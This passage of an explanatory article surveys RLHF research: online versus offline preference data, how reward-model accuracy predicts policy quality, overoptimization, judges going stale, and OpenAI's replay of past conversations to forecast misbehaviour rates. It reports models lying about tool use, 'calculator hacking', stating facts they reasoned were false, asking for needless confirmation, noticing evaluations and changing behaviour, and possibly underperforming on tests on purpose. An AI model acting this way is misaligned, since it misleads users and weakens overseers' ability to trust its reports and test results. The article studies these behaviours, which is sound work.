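To reduce this drift, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed comparisons and applies the drift penalty to fresh, unlabelled replies from the policy. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered its KL divergence from 45 to 27. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still won less often than full online training had in earlier work, so controlling the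 drift recovers only part of the difference.

Fixed comparisons can also change a model's probabilities for replies they don't contain. In another example by Song and colleagues, two features describe three replies: (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C. Each reply starts with a probability of a third. If raters prefer B to A, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second. Lowering the first weight by one unit and raising the second by one changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%, so only C becomes more likely, even though it appears in no comparison. This is welcome if C is the best reply, but in the railway example the same kind of extrapolation sends the robot across the line.

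### Coverage, quality or timing?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for why online training works better than offline training. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters and trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss function, either on fixed pairs or on the policies' own fresh replies. At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better policies on all four tasks, with larger gaps for summarization and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness.

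To test whether coverage explained the gap, the team saved every pair of replies and its label from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed set, except on the chat task, where it came close to the online result. Keeping the pairs in order necessarily reproduced the online run, and shuffling them a little did no harm. The benefit of online data therefore depended on the policy seeing each reply while it was still likely to write something similar.

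The quality of the replies explained even less. Tang and colleagues drew both replies in each pair from the final policy of an online run. That policy was much better than the starting model, but training the starting model on these pairs improved it only slightly. Sets in which at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model worked better, and the original set, whose replies resembled the starting model's, was hard to improve on.

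Coverage mattered more in some conditions. When the policy only imitated the better reply in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. But producing the shuffled set requires running the online training first, so these results are more useful for explaining the gap than for closing it.

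This is puzzling because the fresh replies get their labels from a reward model trained on the same fixed comparisons, so they add no new information about human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, proves that, whatever the comparisons cover, the two routes should end at the same policies if reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and the optimization is perfect. This doesn't contradict Song's result, which assumes a limit on reward scores for online RLHF but not for DPO.

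The team then checked what happens in practice, using the DPO loss for both routes. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each Reddit post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. These are the win rates against human-written summaries, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
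| DPO on fixed comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after fixed DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass over the fixed comparisons brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. The drift penalty doesn't explain it either, because both routes used the same one.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A network can learn a fairly simple reward function from limited comparisons, and online training then looks only for policies that do well by it, whereas DPO has to find a good policy among all possible ones. If this is right, the gap should vanish where judging is as hard as writing. The gap shrank for two-word summaries, to 21.9% against 23.2%. It disappeared when summaries were scored by word overlap with a hidden human summary, which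 a judge can't compute without knowing that summary.

The word-overlap result is the more informative of the two. Song's theory would also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer of them than long ones, so a fixed set covers a larger share. Both tests used small models on one kind of task, so I don't expect them to settle the argument about chatbots.

Work from 2026 still finds an advantage for fresh data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that DPO with repeated rounds of new replies and labels consistently beat DPO on a fixed set. To reduce the cost of those rounds, it proposes an offline method that borrows from the iterative one. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline training of research agents, but its roughly 21,000 pairs come from the fine-tuned model's own attempts at each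 task. The data is therefore close to the starting policy, and Tang and colleagues found that offline training works best on such data.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference data can reveal ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons miss, but only among outputs the model actually produces.

### Which comparisons for which purpose

Fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs are better for teaching the policy to choose among things it already does, and for correcting a reward model after the policy has changed. Comparisons from outside the current behaviour are worth collecting when trying out the other behaviour would be dangerous, when a rater's answer could settle which plausible policy is better, or when the agent will work in conditions that its training didn't include.

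None of these experiments establishes the best ratio of outside data to data from the model's current behaviour. The mixtures that Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tried are a reason not to add outside data indiscriminately, but neither team tested questions chosen to expose a hazard.

The evidence therefore supports spending most of the rating budget on fresh outputs from the current model and a small part on outputs from elsewhere, chosen for a specific purpose. The first purpose is to check behaviour that the reward model scores highly but no rater has seen. A team that can't afford new labels can at least favour existing comparisons between its starting model's replies, and use unlabelled fresh replies to limit drift, as HyPO does.

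The outside comparisons also have to stay in the training set. If the team kept only the latest labels, as Christiano and colleagues did for their games, the one comparison about the railway line would eventually drop out. No other trip crosses the line, so the remaining comparisons would not constrain b.

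## Does accuracy on a fixed set predict how a reward model performs in use?

A team with a reward model wants to know whether it is good enough to train a policy with. Testing this directly takes a full training run, so most teams look at static accuracy first. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define static accuracy as the probability that the reward model ranks two replies in the same order as their true rewards, for prompts and pairs drawn from a stated distribution. The same reward model can have a very different accuracy on another distribution, as the example of filtered pairs showed.

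Suppose a policy has four possible answers to the tenant's question about the deposit, and two reward models, A and B, score them:

| Reply | Share of the policy's replies | True reward | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | almost 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sympathetic note | 50% | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Numbered plan | 40% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Draft letter | 10% | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

A orders all six possible pairs correctly. B gets five right (83%) but wrongly ranks the note above the plan. The policy often writes notes and plans and almost never writes insults. If we draw pairs of different replies from the policy, 69% compare a note with a plan, so B's accuracy falls to 31%.

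Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead a team in the same way if the team's prompts or its policy's replies differ greatly from those in the benchmark.

### A reward model also has to spread its scores

A looks like the obvious choice here, yet B would teach this policy much faster. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more probable if it scores above the average of the policy's own replies, and less probable if it scores below. Take a very simple policy that stores one adjustable number for each reply, with the reply's probability proportional to e raised to that number. One training step changes the number for reply y by

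η × π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where η is the step size and r̄ is the average score of the policy's replies. Apart from the insult, none of A's scores is more than 0.014 from the average, so training on them hardly changes anything. With η = 10, one step on A's scores raises the letter's share from 10% to 10.2%. One step on B's scores raises it to 25%. The average true reward goes from 0.50 to 0.502 with A and to 0.58 with B, even though B wrongly makes the plan less common.

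Razin and colleagues measure the difference by *reward variance*, the average squared distance between r̄ and the scores of the policy's own replies. It is about 0.00004 for A and 0.066 for B. Nearly all of A's score range separates insults from acceptable replies, which doesn't help a policy that doesn't write insults.

For language models in general, the paper proves that the time the average reward takes to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to

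(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores. It follows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that a reward model can suit one policy and be nearly useless for another. (The proofs that compare two reward models cover only simple policies like the one above.) Since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, the comparison makes sense only between reward models on the same scale.

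To test the theory, the team trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. They varied how many of the pairs came from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and took the rest from UltraFeedback's pool. They made a sixth by pushing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the "true" rewards. Four of the six looked like this:

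| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A team choosing among the first three by accuracy on the fixed pool would pick the one that is worst on its own policy's replies.

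After one pass over the training prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's replies and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback's. The average of accuracy and variance had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built as a counterexample. They don't show that accuracy is harmful, and Razin and colleagues don't claim it is. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could decline.

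The team also trained several policies with four public reward models, which scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. No single reward model was best for every policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance throughout. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was too inaccurate.

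### Accuracy and the policies that result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured directly how accuracy relates to the quality of the trained policy. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then served once as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which makes 90 combinations. For each one, the team worked out how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved by training on the copy:

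(true reward after training on the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the truth − true reward at the start)

If the true reward starts at 2 and reaches 6 with the truth but only 5 with the copy, the ratio is 0.75.

The copies' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 when the policy used best-of-n sampling and 0.61 when it trained with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Accuracy is therefore informative, but some copies with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

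RewardBench's replies come from a mixture of models, so Wen and colleagues tried replacing them with replies from the policy's own starting model. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and stayed about the same for PPO, at 0.65. Razin and colleagues' experiment suggests it should have improved. The difference may arise because Wen and colleagues made their copies by randomly flipping labels, which probably makes a reward model worse on all kinds of replies, so the damage shows on pairs from any source. A real reward model may have a more specific fault, such as overrating long letters, which shows only on replies that contain long letters.

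The quality of the replies in the test mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most predictive pairs contained a very good reply and a middling one, presumably because training pushes the policy towards very good replies and the reward model has to judge those correctly. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor replies worked better. The subject of the prompts also mattered, though unevenly. Accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts. The team suspects that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training.

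### Letting users judge the result

Both of these studies used a reward model in place of people, whereas *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real votes. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena on replies from 20 models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 replies to each prompt, all from the same model, so a reward model has to distinguish right from wrong replies that may look very similar.

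To find out which measures on this benchmark predict success, the team trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different well-known reward model. Llama wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the best reply to each prompt, another of the 16 became the rejected reply, and the team trained the matching copy on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these nine models with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

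The best of the nine had an Arena score of 1216, the worst had 1172, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B had 1178. The best model's 38-point lead over the starting model corresponds to winning about 55% of the votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, within the margin of error, so training with these four popular reward models brought no improvement that users noticed.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest, and they suggest that a policy in training can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models had almost no relationship with the Arena scores. A policy learns from individual pairs of responses, and a ranking of whole models averages over those pairs.

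With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of measures and prompt categories, and the highest correlation among many will overstate the real relationship.

The larger limitation is the training method. Frick and colleagues describe their experiment as a full RLHF pipeline, but the reward models only labelled replies that the original Llama had already written, so none had to score replies from a policy that was changing in response to its scores. The team acknowledges that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

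### One benchmark, two uses

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in both ways. For the best-of-n test, Tulu 3 8B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including maths, coding and general knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers it selected. The benchmark's factual questions were the most predictive, probably because spotting invented facts is useful in most subjects.

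Malik and colleagues also used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before this training, and DPO on the same kind of preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to roughly the same level. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying poor reward models but not for ranking the decent ones.

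The policy did much worse when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy had, even if the two starting models were closely related. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but training the first with a reward model built on the second gave poor results. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Some of these mismatched reward models had top scores on the benchmark, and changing the strength of the drift penalty didn't close the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly.

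It is unclear why a different lineage does so much damage. A reward model may give an unfamiliar policy's replies scores that are too close together, as Razin and colleagues' theory allows, or it may misjudge the replies. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model, starting from one's own model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Best-of-n is easier to predict, partly because it uses only the order of the scores. A flat scorer like A therefore picks the right replies, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. The model that writes the replies also stays the same, so the reward model never scores replies that its own scores helped to shape.

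Best-of-n sampling also limits the harm that a single reward model error can do. Suppose the model writes one kind of bad reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model rates it above everything else. With best-of-16, users see it at most 16 times in 10,000, because the reward model can only choose it if it is among the 16 candidates. PPO, by contrast, makes the bad reply a little more probable each time it turns up, and if nothing stops the process, the model can end up writing little else.

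Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that scores on their test set, *Personalized RewardBench*, correlate with both best-of-n and PPO results better than scores on existing benchmarks do. Each pair in the set contains two good replies, one that follows a particular user's wishes and one that deliberately ignores them. On a scale from 1 to 5, human annotators rated both kinds of reply above 4 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria the preferred replies averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5. The best reward model got no more than 76% of the pairs right in any of the three subject areas.

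Part of this improvement comes from the design, which uses the same kind of personal criteria to separate the replies in each pair and to grade the trained policy. This is still a sensible way to build a test, because a team that knows what it wants from the policy can build that distinction into the pairs, while a general benchmark can't do so for every user.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

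In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge, in words, which of two stories is better. Because they had no human raters, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. This model was right on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used it as the reference for everything else. They trained smaller judges to imitate its choices between human-written stories, then used those judges to train policies by online DPO. During that training, the judges chose between pairs of new stories that each policy wrote.

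The clearest case is a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on a fixed set rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. However, the reference model scored the policy trained with the step-250 judge higher than the one trained with the step-300 judge, so choosing the more accurate judge would have produced a worse policy by that measure.

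In a related experiment, a policy trained with a fully trained judge of this kind reached an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. A policy trained with the same judge before any fine-tuning ended at 542, although that judge's static accuracy was only 60%. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The policy trained with the more accurate judge was far better for a while, so which judge produces the better policy depends on when training stops.

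The same reversal appeared between two kinds of judge. Judges that reason first had higher static accuracy than judges that answer immediately at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the judges that answer immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their policies' highest ratings were 126 points higher on average.

Raychev and colleagues are cautious about what caused this. The judges that reason were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with plain imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The team hypothesizes that reasoning that works on human stories may stop working on the policy's stories, but didn't measure this.

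The reference model may share preferences with the judges that came out ahead, because it also answers immediately and belongs to the same family as the judges. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies and preferred the immediate-answer group's story in 42, which is no better than chance. When one policy in that group was at its highest-rated point, 94% of its stories had the same opening line, which few readers would call good writing. The study is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set can fail to predict its usefulness in training, as measured by a given reference model, but much weaker evidence about which judge produces better writers.

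### Overoptimization

Later papers usually cite a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton for overoptimization, where scores keep rising but quality doesn't. Wen and colleagues used its method, in which one reward model stands in for human preferences, and also worked out how much overoptimization to expect at a given accuracy.

In their simplest case, a score is the true reward plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let d be the share of an apparent gain that is real:

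d = variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

If d is 0.65, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1.3 points better. The rest is luck, because choosing the highest scores also selects replies with favourable noise. Accuracy then depends only on d:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π

| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
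|---|---|
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If errors were always random noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall, and a team could estimate the damage from a static test. When Wen and colleagues ran best-of-n with increasing n, the true reward behaved this way in one set of comparisons, where it hardly fell. In another set, which used a different reward model as the truth, it fell for nearly every copy, even though some of these copies were about as accurate as those in the first set. The copies' errors must have included something other than random noise, perhaps types of reply that they consistently overrated. Static accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model gets wrong but doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

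### How reward models and judges age

A reward model can lose accuracy without any change to its own weights, because the replies it has to score change. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured such losses for two kinds of reward model. The explicit kind is the usual separate scorer. The implicit kind comes free with DPO, since a reply that has become more probable than it was under the reference model must be one that the training comparisons favour. Its score is

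β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty.

The team trained explicit and implicit reward models on one dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from other datasets. The two kinds were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the explicit kind ahead in 52% of the experiments. Both were less accurate on the other datasets, where the explicit kind was ahead in 95% of the experiments. The implicit kind's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7. It also did worse when the team changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the replies (from UltraFeedback's pool to a newer Llama model).

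The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO in which a reward model labelled the policy's fresh replies to new prompts. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. The two reward models would have scored equally on held-out pairs from the training data. The experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

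Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how well a judge evaluates models released after its training. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair consisted of a right and a wrong solution by the same model, so the correct choice was always known. They trained three judges by three methods on solutions from each group.

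All nine judges trained on the older models' solutions were less accurate on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop may be due to outdated training data, or a stronger model's wrong solutions may be harder to spot. Comparing judges with different training data on the same test separates these explanations better. On the newer models' solutions, judges trained on such solutions were more accurate than those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

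Updating a judge does little harm to its performance on older models' solutions. On those solutions, judges trained on newer models' solutions were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on older ones. The team also trained three old judges further on new solutions, which reduced their drop between older and newer solutions from 5.5, 3.2 and 1.6 points to 2.9, 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively.

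New questions were a bigger problem for the judges than new models. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on new solutions to problems from the training data and on problems that were not in that data. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 10.2 points. So if a company updates its judge for every new model but always uses the same questions, the judge may still do badly on new questions from users.

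The study covers problems with a single right answer, and its "newer" models date from late 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't show how quickly a judge of advice or style goes out of date. In those areas, the raters' standards may change as well as the replies.

A benchmark can also become less useful as developers tune their reward models to it. Frick and colleagues found that, among the strong reward models in their experiment, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to have worse results in the Arena. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and Malik and colleagues see signs that developers had tuned their models to the first version. New prompts and replies make a benchmark harder again, at least until developers tune to those as well. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, but a reward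 model's score on the new set won't be comparable with scores on the old one.

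## Do old user conversations predict how a new model will behave?

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford, was one of the first papers to check its test prompts against real use. The team tested models on 805 instructions compiled from several public collections and on instructions people had typed into a live demo of Alpaca, Stanford's small chatbot. For each set, they calculated each model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, using language models in place of human raters. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets.

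If a test ranks models in the same order as real use does, a company can use it to choose between them, but not to learn how often the chosen model will go wrong. Suppose one model makes up a legal deadline in 2% of its replies on a test set, and another does so in 6%. If the rates in real use are 0.02% and 0.06%, the test ranks the two correctly but overstates both rates a hundredfold. The correlation between test rates and real rates wouldn't show the overstatement either, because it stays the same when every test rate is multiplied by 100. Yet the decision to release a model may well depend on whether it invents a deadline once in 50 replies or once in 5,000.

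How often a model shows a given behavior in real use is hard to predict from ordinary tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to predict the rates themselves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old users' conversations with a model that the company has not yet released:

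1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *conversation prefix*) and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a software environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
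4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions labels every new reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels replies to real users, and the team compares the two rates.

In the tenant's conversation about the deposit, the prefix might contain five messages from the tenant and four replies from the old model. The new model reads all nine and writes the tenth message.

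The forecast is a version of the deployed score from earlier:

forecast = Σ p_old(x) π_new(y | x) g(x, y)

The contexts come from the old model's traffic (p_old) and the replies come from the new model (π_new), so the team doesn't need importance weights for the outputs. Here g is a binary score instead of a rating: 1 if the grader finds the misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some are disallowed content, such as harassment or extremist material, and others are deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

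GPT-5 Thinking, rather than human raters, labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If it misses half of all invented search results both before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though it is half the true rate. The comparison therefore tests how well the team can predict GPT-5 Thinking's labels. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they don't report a new comparison with human judgments.

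The sample also leaves out a good deal of ChatGPT use. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with a file attached, such as one where a tenant uploads a lease.

### Comparing the forecasts with simpler ones

OpenAI already had a test, Challenging Prompts, that used fewer resources to judge whether a new model would be worse than the last one. It consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so there are 27 changes in rates to predict over three releases.

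In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. None of the models produced any on that test, so they tied, and the team counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without these three cases, the lead is much smaller, with deployment simulation right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven.

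Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Counting every change is the fairer comparison for a release decision, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change a lot.

Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

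The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's real rates varied so widely, from about 2 to 322 in 100,000 replies. Any forecast that correctly separates common misbehaviours from rare ones will correlate well with those rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulated forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

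These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

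The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For harassment and the last two rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the old rates. This means they published the hypothesis and the way they would test it before looking at the results. If a misbehaviour turns up K times in N replies, their scoring rule gives a forecast p the penalty

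−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is lowest when p equals the real rate, K/N. Simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the old rates. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The result therefore does not support the hypothesis.

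This rule gives common misbehaviours the most weight, so the outcome depended largely on a few of them. Simulation did much better on lying about tools but worse by nearly the same amount on false facts. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking.

The team points out that simulation predicted better than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is a weak defence, because using the old rates as a forecast assumes no change, which is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those cases. Simulation did better on three of the nine misbehaviours that changed less.

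Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The team registered one set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

The team made two corrections afterwards. One fixed GPT-5.2's rate for false facts, which the team had entered as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured simulation. The other improved the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts. Simulation still beat the improved estimates for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

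### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

GPT-5.1 introduced a new misbehaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that the audit of a simulated deployment would have found this before GPT-5.1 came out. They know of no other new misbehaviour in these releases, and they acknowledge that one fairly common habit is limited evidence of what the audit would catch.

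Two releases later, simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. A company that relied on this forecast would have believed the problem was nearly solved.

To find out where such errors come from, the team compared three rates for each misbehaviour:

- A is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's users. This is the forecast.
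- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from its own users, still in the simulated environment.
- C is GPT-5.4's real rate.

The gap between A and B shows the effect of using old prefixes, and the gap between B and C shows the effect of the simulated environment. The two multiply:

C / A = (B / A) × (C / B)

If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 60, the old prefixes account for a factor of 2 and the environment for a factor of 3, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. If C is 10 instead, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct, even though each part is off by a factor of 2.

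The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether old conversations can stand in for new ones. The factor of 2.5 includes both the effect of making GPT-5.4 continue another model's conversations and any change in what people asked. However, the two models are closely related versions in the same product, and their traffic was only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

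More recent prefixes might reduce the error further. For the typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The system prompt also changed during those weeks, so the users may not be the cause of the variation.

The team suspects that the environment went wrong mainly because the simulation produced replies with different software from the real product. It has since fixed this. Many replies also depend on things outside the conversation, which is a harder problem. If the old model searched the web in March, the same search in April may give different results. A coding agent may depend on hundreds of such steps, and developers can't safely let an unreleased agent edit live files to see whether it does damage.

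OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real ending from a pair containing one real and one simulated ending. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

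In the same experiment, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, which is better evidence than fooling a judge. It doesn't settle how well the method predicts a new agent's behaviour, because a new agent may act differently and need tool responses that the original session doesn't contain. The tool simulator then has less information to work from.

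Simulation is also a poor way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI reports a practical limit of about one in 200,000 messages in its own experiments. A team can replay more of the risky conversations and weight the results to match how often those conversations actually occur, but it still can't find a failure that requires a tool the old users didn't have or a kind of request they never made.

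### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

A forecast is no use if the model behaves well only during the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behaviour, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release.

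Williams and colleagues checked whether replayed conversations look like tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work, in fresh sessions, and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also had a monitor read the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which means thinking about who is overseeing the work and how they will judge it:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming |
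|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
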